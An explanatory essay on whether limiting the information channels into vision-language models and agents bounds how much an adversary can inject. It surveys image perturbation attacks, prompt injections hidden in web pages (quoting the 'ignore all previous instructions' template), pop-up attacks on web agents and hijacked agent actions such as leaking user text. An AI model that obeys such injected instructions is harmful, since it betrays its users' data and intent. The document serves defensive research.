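# Can narrowing the information channels into an AI model bound how much an adversary can inject?

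## What are the channels into a model, and what can an adversary send through them?

A channel into an AI model is any path by which data from outside reaches the model or one of its parts. A chatbot that accepts photographs has one channel for text and another for images. An agent, meaning a model that acts for its user by clicking links, running code or sending email, also takes in data from the web pages it opens, the documents it retrieves and the results its tools return. Strangers write much of that material, and some do so to change what the model does. The payload is the part of an input that an adversary chooses for this purpose.

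Defences that try to recognise a payload, or instruct the model not to obey it, have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Narrowing the channel is a different approach, meant to limit how much an adversary can inject, whatever they write. Whether it can work depends first on what the channels look like.

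### An image on its way into a model

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up each token's embedding, a stored list of numbers, and does all later computation on these embeddings rather than on letters.

In a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, a picture reaches the same place by a longer route. An image encoder cuts the picture into square patches, often 14 pixels on a side, and computes a vector for each patch. For one common encoder, CLIP, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Q-MLLM*, give the sizes: 576 patches per image, and 1,024 numbers per patch. A further component, the connector, turns these into vectors of the length that the language model uses for text. The results are visual tokens. The model places them in a row with the text embeddings and computes its answer from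 the whole row:

answer = language model( connector( encoder( image ) ), text embeddings )

After that point, the model treats the two kinds of input in much the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the Qwen2.5-VL models as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token". Some models put special markers at the start and end of the image, but the vectors between the markers still take part in the same computation as the user's words.

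Connectors differ in how much they compress the image. The open model LLaVA uses a single linear layer. Qwen2.5-VL joins four neighbouring patch vectors and passes them through a small two-layer network to produce one visual token, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 starts from a larger image, 896 pixels square, and averages its 4,096 patches down to a 16 × 16 grid of 256 visual tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.

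Counting visual tokens can understate how wide the image channel is. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes additional connectors that take features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder and add them directly to the vectors inside the first three layers of the language model. Each image position therefore delivers three more vectors without increasing the number of tokens.

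### A web page on its way into an agent

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a browser agent observes the page, picks an action, applies it to the live page, and observes the result. The channel therefore reopens at every step, so an adversary who fails to influence the agent through a page once can try again.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) sorts web agents by what they read from a page. Some read the rendered pixels, some read the HTML source or the browser's internal model of it, and some read the accessibility tree, which is the browser's outline of buttons, links and labels for screen readers. Many agents combine these. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on web agents, the agent receives the task, the page address, its own previous action, the accessibility tree and a screenshot at each step.

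Each of these representations lets different parts of the page through. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, the blogger Saxton (2026) built a mock council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden from visitors. The software that extracts text for the model dropped two of the six, one in an HTML comment and one in an image description. It passed on the other four as ordinary page text, including one in white letters on a white background and one in a block that browsers never display.

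Site owners and others already put instructions for AI systems in live web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 such instructions. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not render. The researchers then ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, presenting such pages in four formats. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when given plain extracted text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the format kept the page's structure.

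That last comparison suggests that a narrower channel isn't automatically safer. Plain text carries less information than the original page, because an extractor has removed the markup. Yet it did more harm, apparently because the markup had helped the models identify the instruction as a stray comment or a header. The absolute rates offer little reassurance, since 54 stock templates, mostly variations on "ignore all previous instructions", account for 95% of the cases.

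*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes an agent's input as a system policy, a user's instruction, retrieved content and tool output, all of which the model processes as a single sequence. A warning such as "the following text is untrusted" adds tokens to that sequence without removing any, so it may change how the model behaves but does not narrow the channel.

### Discrete tokens and continuous vectors

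A text token is chosen from a finite list, with no values in between, whereas an image becomes a set of vectors that can vary almost smoothly. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) includes this difference in its definition of a vision-language model. A digital image is also discrete, since each colour value in a pixel is usually one of 256 levels, but the steps are so fine that attackers ignore them while building an attack and round the values at the end.

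Smoothness matters because it makes an attacker's search easier. Someone who has the model's weights can compute its gradients, which show whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would make the desired output more likely. The attacker nudges all the pixels in the helpful direction and repeats. With text, the same calculation points to a spot between tokens, so the attacker has to jump to a real token. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) notes that this jump loses precision gained along the way. The best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), tests many candidate token swaps instead. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 queries in all, to optimise 20 tokens.

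In an early experiment with text and image attacks, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make chat models produce toxic phrases. When the attacker controlled 30 text tokens, the better of two gradient-guided attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a model tuned to avoid such output. Attacks through an image succeeded every time on all four vision-language models they tested.

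This does not show that text is a safer channel, because the standard attacks often miss token sequences that work. The researchers used brute force to find short token sequences that pushed the older model GPT-2 into a rare output, then ran the standard attacks on the same problems, where a solution was known to exist. The better attack found one in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens.

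A discrete channel may protect a model because it has too little capacity for a harmful payload, or because it has enough capacity but makes the payload hard to find. These are easy to confuse, and the second kind of protection lasts only until someone finds a better search method. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on text unreliable, but they succeeded with reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and a competition among more than 500 human participants.

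### What the adversary wants

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) groups attacks by objective: incorrect output, forbidden output, control over instructions and actions, and poisoned training. Poisoning reaches a model through its training data, so restricting what the finished model reads cannot undo it. The concern here is with inputs at run time, where it helps to separate four aims.

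The mildest result of an attack is a wrong answer, as when a model misdescribes a photograph or a shopping agent judges a poor product to be good because of a fake review. A jailbreak makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. An exact output is a particular string chosen by the attacker, such as a link to a malicious site. A hijacked action is something an agent does that its user never asked for, such as forwarding private mail.

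Adversaries usually hijack an agent's actions through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in third-party data. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt injection narrowly, excluding jailbreaks and false data that misleads an agent without changing its task. The false review is therefore not a prompt injection under this definition, and a defence can fully meet its stated goal without stopping it.

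### Small changes, whole images and plain words

The form of the payload doesn't depend on the attacker's aim. In the classic setting, the attacker starts with an ordinary picture and can change each pixel only slightly, so that people don't notice. The limit on the change is called the perturbation budget, or epsilon. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. An attacker who controls only an advertisement on a page may be able to fill a small patch however they like, and an attacker whose image no person will inspect doesn't need to limit the changes at all.

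Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, compared these conditions on one version of LLaVA. For each attack, they optimised a single image to work whatever the user typed alongside it, and tested it on requests not used in training. One image had to make the model output an exact sentence containing a link. Another had to make the model copy the user's text into a command that emails it to the attacker, a small example of a hijacked action. A third had to jailbreak the model. For comparison, they gave GCG 32 text tokens and no image.

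| What the attacker may change | Exact string | Leak by email command | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary image) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Every pixel, up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Every pixel, up to 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Every pixel, up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| A fixed patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 95% | 4% | not tested |
| The whole image, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 32 text tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

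Some aims are harder to achieve than others. A patch covering 7% of the image was enough to make the model output a fixed sentence, but it was nearly useless for the leak, which requires the model to reproduce a template exactly and fill in what the user wrote. Text worked well for the jailbreak and badly for the other two aims. Success rises steeply between 2/255 and 4/255, but this only shows where this search method stopped working on this model, and other attacks may still work below that point.

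A payload can also be readable text. *SnapGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for agents that work from screenshots, distinguishes attacks on pixels from attacks that write instructions into the rendered page. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did not allow the attacker to manipulate pixels. Their attacker shows the agent a pop-up with an ordinary message, such as a notice that the session has expired, and a button that leads to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a malicious download. With up to ten rounds of feedback to reword the pop-up against each defence, the attack reached its final goal about 92% of the time on average, both for agents that saw only screenshots and for agents that also received a list of page elements.

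Readable text is the hard case for any scheme that compresses images. A web agent must be able to read words such as "Sign in" on a button, so the compression has to preserve them. The screenshot's limited information even helped the attacker here, because the button's destination appeared only in the HTML, which a defence that inspected only pixels could not check.

Attackers also differ in access. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, as Bailey and colleagues could. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the output text, sometimes with the model's probabilities. The difference matters in practice, because images that Bailey and colleagues optimised on one model had a 0% success rate on another. It matters less for attacks in plain words, and the pop-up attacker did not have the weights. That attacker did know how each defence worked, which makes the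 attack adaptive. A claim that a channel is safe means little until the channel has been tested against an adaptive attack.

### Counting in bits

Bits measure how much a channel can carry. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a component reads incoming customer emails and passes only a department field, with 8 permitted values, to the agent that handles the emails. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any of the 8 values, so the field carries at most 3 bits. In general, a channel that can take N different values has a nominal capacity of log₂ N bits.

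Entropy is the average information in what actually comes through, and it depends on how often each value occurs. If the value x has probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy is the full 3 bits when all 8 departments are equally common. If half of all emails concern billing and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven departments, the entropy falls to about 2.4 bits, because the field is easier to guess.

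Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, again on average. It is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose the departments are equally common and the agent checks only whether the email belongs to one of the four that deal with money. The result has 1 bit of mutual information with the field, and the other 2 bits go unused. Processing the result further cannot recover them, by a theorem called the data processing inequality.

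Entropy and mutual information are averages over some pattern of use. The figure of 2.4 bits describes ordinary mail, but an adversary can pick the rarest department every time. Nominal capacity holds whatever the sender does and can be calculated from the design, but it is a limit per message, so ten emails can carry 30 bits. Mutual information can give a much tighter figure but is hard to establish from tests. Alpay and Alpay use it for the opposite direction, secrets leaking out of an agent, and caution that finding no planted marker in the output does not prove zero leakage, since the model may have paraphrased the secret.

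Designers have several ways to make a channel narrower:

- A query transformer summarises an image in a fixed, small number of vectors.
- Token compression drops or merges tokens, so that fewer of them reach the language model.
- Vector quantisation replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a finite list, the codebook.
- An information bottleneck is a training method that penalises a model for keeping more about its input than the task needs.
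- Added noise blurs the input or the vectors inside the model, so that fine differences no longer get through.
- A typed interface lets a component that reads untrusted text pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list.

For each of these channels, we can ask how many bits an adversary can send and how much harm those bits can do. The number of bits doesn't determine the harm. An attacker with 3 bits per email cannot dictate a sentence to the agent. But if one of the 8 departments is "refunds" and the agent pays every request routed there, the attacker can get a payment with a single email.

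## What does information theory guarantee when a channel is narrowed?

A narrow channel limits how many different things an attacker can make a model do. The proof takes a few lines and needs no assumptions about how the model works inside.

### The counting bound

Let u be the untrusted data, for example an email from a stranger, and let t be everything the model receives from trusted sources, such as its system prompt and the user's request. A channel turns u into a value z, and z has only N possible values. The model computes its behaviour y, meaning everything it writes and does, from t and z:

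z = c(u)

y = f(t, z)

If t is fixed, the attacker can write any u, but every u becomes one of the N values of z. A deterministic model does the same thing whenever it gets the same t and z, so the attacker can cause at most N behaviours. One of them is what the model would have done with honest data, so at most N − 1 are new.

If a component reads customer emails and passes only one of 8 department names to an agent, the agent will do one of at most 8 things, even if an attacker spends a month optimising an email. This holds even when the component is a language model that follows every injected instruction, as long as ordinary code rejects any output that isn't on the list. A defence that relies on a model to recognise payloads has no such limit, because if the model misses a payload, the whole payload gets through.

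Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same t and z can lead to different outputs. The attacker then chooses among at most N probability distributions over behaviours. The model may still do something harmful by chance under one of these distributions, and an attacker who can keep trying will eventually see it happen.

The bound makes some goals almost impossible to achieve. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to send money to a particular ten-digit account number. There are 10 billion such numbers, and for a given t the 8 department names can lead to at most 8 of them. The attacker has almost no chance of getting the chosen number into the payment unless it already appears somewhere the agent will look, such as the user's list of suppliers.

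A small N also makes complete testing possible. For any one user request, a developer can run the agent on all 8 department names and check every outcome an attacker could cause. Testing a 30-bit channel this way would take more than a billion runs.

### The same limit in bits

In bits, the limit is log₂ N. The data processing inequality extends it to everything the model computes afterwards. Write U, Z and Y for the untrusted data, the channel's value and the model's behaviour as random variables. If Y depends on U only through Z, then

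I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; Z)

The proof works out in two ways how much Z and Y together reveal about U:

I(U; Z, Y) = I(U; Z) + I(U; Y | Z)

I(U; Z, Y) = I(U; Y) + I(U; Z | Y)

Once Z is known, Y reveals nothing further about U, so I(U; Y | Z) is zero and the first line equals I(U; Z). Mutual information is never negative, so the second line is at least I(U; Y). Therefore I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; Z). Since I(U; Z) can't exceed the entropy of Z, which is at most log₂ N, the behaviour reveals at most log₂ N bits about what the attacker wrote. The same steps work with the trusted input held fixed.

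No later layer, however capable, can reconstruct the part of a payload that the channel dropped. But a model can add a lot of content of its own. For example, the department name "refunds" carries 3 bits, but it may lead the agent to carry out a forty-step refund procedure. Those steps come from the agent's instructions and training, so the attacker only has to select them.

### Repeated messages and side paths

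An attacker who can send one of N values through the channel k times can send up to N^k different sequences, which carry at most k log₂ N bits. A browser agent that receives one of 8 values at each of 50 steps takes in up to 150 bits, about as much as 18 characters of plain text.

The amount of attacker-written data that can affect a single decision depends on the agent's memory. If the agent forgets each email before it opens the next, no single decision depends on more than 3 bits of that data, although the attacker may influence many decisions. If it keeps notes, its tenth decision can depend on all 30 bits from the first ten emails. An attacker who can also choose the hour at which an email arrives has 24 options, which adds another 4.6 bits if the agent's behaviour depends on the time.

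The bound also requires that untrusted data has no other way in. McCamant and Ernst (2008), in *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, studied the reverse problem, secrets leaking out of programs. They modeled a program as a network of pipes. The most that can flow from the secret to the output is the capacity of the narrowest cut separating them, and a cut has to cross every path between the two. They applied the method to five real programs, three of them with more than 250,000 lines of code, and found a previously unknown bug that violated one program's security policy.

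The same reasoning applies to injection. If the component that reads emails also passes on the sender's display name, the 3-bit limit no longer holds, because the attacker can write whatever they like in that field. The extra connectors in Qwen3-VL are a similar side path, so counting only visual tokens misses the information that passes through them.

### Contamination

Security researchers defined a measure of injected information well before language models became common. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, call it contamination. It is the mutual information between the untrusted input and the trusted output, given the trusted input:

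contamination = I(U; Y | T)

We can measure an attacker's influence by how much an observer could learn about the attacker's input from the output, because if the observer could learn nothing, then writing something else would have made no difference.

Their simplest example is a program that takes one trusted bit and one untrusted bit, both random, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (xor). Someone who knows the trusted bit can work out the attacker's bit from the output, so contamination is 1 bit. If the measure were not conditioned on the trusted bit ("given T"), it would be zero, because the output alone looks random whatever the attacker sends.

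Leaving out the condition can also produce a false alarm. In *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, Chothia, Novakovic and Singh describe a case in which the attacker copies the trusted input and the program outputs the trusted input. The output then matches the attacker's data perfectly, although the attacker had no influence on it.

The total contamination from several runs can be less than the sum of the amounts from each run. In another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, one run of a program exposes the last bit of an untrusted number and the next run exposes the last two bits. The total is 2 bits rather than 3, since one bit came through twice. For the same reason, k log₂ N is an upper limit, which an attacker reaches only if every message adds something new.

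In the worst case, the attacker chooses inputs to maximise contamination. If the model is deterministic and t is fixed, contamination then equals the counting bound, which is the logarithm of the number of behaviours the attacker can cause. Clarkson and Schneider cite earlier work by Newsome, McCamant and Song, who used that logarithm to measure attackers' influence on real programs.

### Suppression

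An attacker can also do damage by destroying information, without controlling what replaces it. Clarkson and Schneider call this suppression, and measure it as H(T | Y), the uncertainty about the trusted input that remains for someone who sees the output. Three small programs, each with one random trusted bit t and in two cases a random untrusted bit u, show that suppression and contamination are different things:

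| Output of the program | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| t and u side by side | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| t xor random noise from the program itself | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| t xor u | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Many programs, such as summarizers, are supposed to discard most of their input. For these, the journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), defines a separate measure called program suppression, which is the amount of information about the correct output that the actual output does not convey. In one example from the conference paper, a program should add up ten random bits, but a common programming error makes it also add an eleventh value that the attacker controls. If the attacker sets that value to a random bit, the output loses about 0.93 bits of information about the correct sum.

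In that example the attacker injects one bit and destroys about one bit. With a language model, an attacker can destroy far more than they inject. Suppose an assistant summarises contracts but refuses whenever a scanner reports "unsafe document". The scanner's report carries 1 bit, so contamination is at most 1 bit, but an attacker who triggers the refusal destroys the whole summary, however long it would have been. The quantity log₂ N therefore limits how much an attacker can inject, but not how much they can suppress.

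Chothia and colleagues illustrate the difference with Libor, a reference interest rate that averaged estimates from banks, some of which tried to rig it. Contamination is low if a dishonest bank has little control over the final figure. The bank might still disrupt the estimate enough to hide the true rate.

### Why averages mislead

The gap between average and worst-case bits can be very large. Consider a filter that replaces every document with the phrase "nothing to report", unless the document begins with one particular string, in which case it passes on the next 10,000 bits unchanged. If one ordinary document in a million begins with that string, the filter lets through about 0.01 bits per document on average. An attacker who knows the string can get 10,000 bits through every time, enough for a page of instructions. Nominal capacity reflects this worst case, since the filter has more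 than 2^10,000 possible outputs.

Clarkson and Schneider consider a user who holds beliefs about how the attacker chooses inputs, and they measure contamination by how much those beliefs improve after the user sees the output. They prove that average contamination equals the mutual information if the user's original beliefs were correct. An average estimated from ordinary traffic can therefore be wrong, because it in effect assumes that attackers write like ordinary correspondents.

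Research on leaks ran into a similar difficulty. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) argued that measures built on Shannon entropy and mutual information fail to give good guarantees against an attacker who gets one try at guessing a secret. Two programs can leak about the same number of bits on average while one of them makes the secret much easier to guess. In *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, Smith (2011) studied an alternative called min-entropy leakage, which is based on the chance of guessing correctly in one try.

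The safe ways to measure injection are to count the possible values or to maximise over everything the attacker might send. Both can overstate the danger, since a model may respond to many values in the same way.

### What the count leaves out

The counting bound treats all behaviours alike, so it can't rank them by harm. One bit is enough for an attacker if it decides whether a bank approves or refuses a loan, while thousands of bits that select a web page's background picture may do no harm at all. What matters to the user is the worst behaviour among those the attacker can reach:

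worst case = the maximum, over all N values of z, of harm(f(t, z))

Removing values from the list can't raise this maximum, and lowers it only if the most harmful value is removed. For example, if a developer cuts the department list from 8 to 4 but keeps "refunds", the channel carries at most 2 bits instead of 3, but the risk of a fraudulent refund is no lower.

An attacker's payload also uses the same capacity as honest data. Suppose an agent must be able to pay honest invoices for any amount up to 10,000 dollars, to the cent. There are about a million possible amounts, so the channel must carry about 20 bits. A fraudulent invoice can use the same 20 bits, and narrowing the channel further would mean rejecting or rounding some honest amounts. In general, if an agent must be able to give M different responses to honest data from a source, an attacker who can write that data can cause any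 of the M responses. To tell honest data from the attacker's, the agent needs information from elsewhere, such as a purchase order that the user has approved.

### A bound for models that control robots

A recent theorem seems to link narrow channels to a loss of capability. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and output a robot's next movement. The main test model, OpenVLA-7B, outputs seven numbers per step, each with 256 possible levels. In earlier work that Tai cites, pixel changes of up to 16/255 cut OpenVLA-7B's success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, from 95% to under 5%.

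Let X be the clean input and X′ = X + δ the attacked one, where δ is the attacker's perturbation. Let A and A′ be the model's actions on each, and A* the action of a human expert. The theorem is:

I(A*; A) + [ I(A; A′) − I(A; δ) ] ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X′)

Tai calls I(A*; A) capability, because it measures how much the model's action reveals about the expert's. The bracket is Tai's measure of robustness, and the right-hand side is the budget. The proof has three steps:

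1. Capability equals H(A*) − H(A* | A). Entropy is never negative, so capability is at most H(A*).
2. The model computes A from X and A′ from X′. Applying the data processing inequality twice gives I(A; A′) ≤ I(A; X′) ≤ I(X; X′).
3. Mutual information is never negative, so subtracting I(A; δ) can only make the left-hand side smaller.

Adding these gives the theorem. Tai measures information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 4/255 the budget is about 5,000 nats, nearly all of it from I(X; X′), since H(A*) is only about 26. OpenVLA receives the image only through a fixed encoder, so Tai also derives a version of the theorem that uses the encoder's output in place of the raw image. At 8/255 the budget in this version is 86 to 142 nats, depending on the set of tasks. Measured capability is about 7.5 nats and robustness about 1 to 1.5.

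Tai's proof doesn't support Tai's conclusion that any change of architecture "must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget". It shows that capability is at most H(A*) and, separately, that robustness is at most I(X; X′). Adding these limits gives a limit on the total, but the proof doesn't rule out reaching both at once. A trade-off would require a joint limit lower than their sum.

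One of Tai's own propositions gives a counterexample, in which capability and robustness both reach their maximum values at the same time. In it, the correct action is the input itself, the model outputs its input unchanged, and the perturbation is independent of the input. There may still be a trade-off against attackers who adapt to the image, and other work has proved one for certain classifiers, but it doesn't follow from this theorem.

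The experiments don't show a trade-off either. Tai compares OpenVLA with four defended versions and lists the same capability, 7.54 nats, for all five. The finding of zero violations in 308 test conditions isn't evidence for or against a trade-off, because a correct theorem has no violations either way.

I(X; X′) measures how much information about the clean image X survives in the attacked image X′. Tai describes it as the capacity of the adversarial channel, which wrongly suggests that it measures how much an attacker can inject. With no attack, X′ equals X and the term is at its maximum. If the attacker replaces the whole picture with an unrelated one, the term is zero, although the attacker now controls everything the model sees.

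The effect of JPEG compression fits this reading. On LIBERO-Spatial, one of the four sets of tasks, compressing the attacked image at 8/255 raised the encoder's share of the budget from 87 to 156 nats because more of the clean image came through. If this share measured injection, compression should have lowered it by removing part of the perturbation.

Tai's measure of robustness has a related weakness. It rewards any dependable relation between the clean and the attacked action, so an attack that reversed every movement of the robot would leave I(A; A′) at its maximum. The results on LIBERO-Spatial show how far this can drift from success at the task:

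| Pixel budget | Surviving encoder information (estimate) | Measured robustness | Successful episodes out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 188.5 nats | 1.26 nats | 5 |
| 4/255 | 134.3 nats | 1.35 nats | 4 |
| 8/255 | 87.1 nats | 1.37 nats | 2 |
| 16/255 | 58.3 nats | 1.46 nats | 0 |

Six episodes per row is a small sample, and the differences in measured robustness are close to the noise. Even so, a useful measure of robustness should fall sharply when the robot goes from five successes to none.

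Subtracting I(A; δ) doesn't fix this. Tai intends the term to remove credit for actions that merely pass on the perturbation, but it measures how much information δ shares with A, the action the model takes on the clean image, and the attacker's influence would appear in A′ instead.

Tai also reports a correlation of −0.84 between unused budget and success across four clean and four attacked conditions. The unused budget given for the clean conditions equals H(A*) minus capability and robustness, so Tai counted I(X; X′) as zero there, although it should be at its maximum without an attack. Correcting this would give the clean conditions the most unused budget and would probably make the correlation positive. Across the four attack strengths in the table, the correlation is 0.96.

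The budgets of 5,000 and 86 to 142 nats are less secure than the theorem because they are estimates rather than proven ceilings. Tai computes I(X; X′) with a formula for Gaussian noise that is independent of the image. Tai argues that the formula also covers attacks designed for a particular image, but it need not. For example, if an attacker brightens every pixel by the same small amount and no pixel reaches its maximum, anyone who knows the amount can subtract it and recover the clean image exactly, so no information is lost, however large the formula's noise term.

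The relevant quantity for injection is contamination, I(δ; A′ | X), which the theorem does not bound. Each robot action consists of seven numbers with 256 levels each, so there are at most 2^56 possible actions per step, which limits contamination to 56 bits per step. This limit comes from the robot's controls and would be the same for an image channel of any width.

### A similar bound for code models

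Tai (2026), in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, applies the same construction to models that write programs. Here p is a clean prompt and p′ an altered one, and "retention" is the information shared between the programs written from each. The sum of capability and retention is at most the entropy of the correct solution plus I(p; p′). This bound again adds separate upper limits on the two quantities, so it forces no trade-off between them.

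The paper's main result points in the other direction and gives a minimum. Let h be a filter that cleans up prompts before the model sees them, and let C be the task. Then

I(h(p); h(p′)) ≥ H(C) − H(C | h(p)) − H(C | h(p′))

If both filtered prompts still identify the task, they must share the information that identifies it. Using the examples included in the prompts, Tai calculates that filters which preserve this information must leave at least 0.84 nats of shared information on HumanEval and 1.20 nats on MBPP, two benchmarks of programming problems. These figures allow for up to 5 percentage points of additional errors.

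The inequality is correct, but Tai treats the shared information as leakage that a good defence should reduce. A perfect filter would remove every alteration, so h(p′) would equal h(p). The two filtered prompts would then share all their information but carry none about what the attacker had changed. Tai's audit requires an estimate of the shared information to go down. Of 28 combinations of model and filter that preserved the models' test scores, 24 failed to lower it, and the other four had lost information about the examples in the prompt. A filter that removed every attack could fail the same test, so those failures don't show that the filters let attacks through.

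## How many bits can pass, and how much output do they control?

A channel's nominal capacity is usually the number of values that come through times the bits needed to specify each one. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. A perturbation budget of 8/255 allows 17 options for each value (up to 8 steps up or down, or no change). That is log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits per value, or about 615,000 bits for the whole image.

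The same arithmetic works for narrower channels. A typical query transformer outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each. Q-MLLM, which Zhao and colleagues designed to resist attacks, takes each of its 576 patch vectors from a codebook of 16,000. Meta's Chameleon turns an image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) reports a successful attack on TiTok, a tokeniser that describes an image in only 128 tokens. Codebooks for such tokenisers often have 4,096 or 8,192 entries.

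The last column of the table converts each capacity into text tokens, at 15.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of 50,000.

| Channel | Calculation | Nominal capacity | Same capacity in text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers, 16 bits per number | 576 × 1,024 × 16 | 9,437,184 bits | 605,000 |
| 224 × 224 colour image, changed by up to 8/255 | 150,528 × log₂ 17 | about 615,000 bits | 39,400 |
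| Query transformer, 32 vectors of 768 numbers, 16 bits per number | 32 × 768 × 16 | 393,216 bits | 25,200 |
| Chameleon, 1,024 tokens, 8,192 codebook entries | 1,024 × 13 | 13,312 bits | 853 |
| Q-MLLM, 576 patches, 16,000 codebook entries | 576 × log₂ 16,000 | about 8,044 bits | 515 |
| 128 image tokens, 8,192 codebook entries | 128 × 13 | 1,664 bits | 107 |
| 128 image tokens, 4,096 codebook entries | 128 × 12 | 1,536 bits | 98 |
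| Text suffix of 20 tokens | 20 × log₂ 50,000 | about 312 bits | 20 |

The number of visual tokens is a poor guide to capacity. Q-MLLM passes 18 times as many vectors as the query transformer, but its capacity is 49 times lower because each vector is chosen from 16,000 entries, which takes only 14 bits. Each of the query transformer's vectors contains 768 sixteen-bit numbers, or 12,288 bits. Q-MLLM's total of 8,044 bits could still specify any text of 515 tokens, about a page.

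Q-MLLM has a second codebook, with 128 entries that describe the image as a whole. At run time the model uses it only to decide whether to refuse the image as toxic. A refusal adds just one possible behaviour, so the total stays at about 8,044 bits.

The 576 patch vectors in the first row can't carry the full 9.4 million bits, because the encoder computes them from a 336 × 336 pixel image, which holds only 2.7 million bits even if the attacker chooses every pixel.

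### Why attackers can't use all of it

The capacities in the table are upper limits, and an attacker can use only part of them. The attacker usually can't write to the channel directly. Someone attacking a query transformer, for example, chooses pixels, and most combinations of the transformer's 24,576 output numbers may not correspond to any image. Much of what passes through the channel also has little effect on the language model's answer. Changing the last few bits of a 16-bit number, for instance, rarely affects it.

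Discrete channels have spare capacity too. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked models that use TiTok, even the failed attacks changed about 125 of the 128 tokens on average. Many different token sequences must therefore lead to the same answer.

Nominal capacity is also a poor predictor of which attacks succeed. For a 224 × 224 image, a budget of 2/255 gives the attacker 5 options per value, or about 350,000 bits in total. A budget of 4/255 gives 9 options and about 477,000 bits, roughly a third more. Yet Bailey and colleagues' exact-string attack always failed at the smaller budget and nearly always worked at the larger one. Both budgets provide hundreds of times more bits than the string needs, so a lack of bits didn't cause the failures at 2/255.

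### How much output one vector controls

To find out how much an attacker can do with a channel, someone has to measure it. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, made the first direct measurement for language models. The attacker in these experiments can change the vectors that a language model computes on, as an image or a retrieved document in vector form might. Each experiment went as follows:

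1. Pick a random string of tokens as the context and look up the embeddings.
2. Pick another random string, t tokens long, as the target.
3. Add a perturbation to the first a embeddings. Use the model's gradients to adjust it for up to 300 steps, so that the target becomes more likely.
4. Let the model continue the context, always taking its most likely next token. The attack succeeds only if the whole continuation matches the target.

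For each a, Fort found the target length at which the success rate fell to 50%. This length, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of attacked vectors. Fort then made the task harder in two ways. In some runs the attacker could change only a random fraction f of the numbers in each vector. In others, a single perturbation had to work on n contexts at once, each with its own target. All of these results fit one law:

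t_max = κ f a / n

The constant κ is the attack multiplier, the number of output tokens an attacker can set by fully controlling one vector. Doubling n halves the length of each target because the same perturbation has to specify twice as many strings. On a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the results for 12 combinations of a, f and n fell close to a single line.

Fort also expressed the result in bits. If a vector has d numbers of p bits each and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

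χ = d p / (κ log₂ V)

Attack resistance is the number of input bits the attacker must control for each bit of output. In the smallest Pythia model, a vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. The paper mistakenly gives 2,048 at one point. By controlling one vector, the attacker can dictate 24.2 tokens of 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, so the attack resistance is about 22.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
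|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
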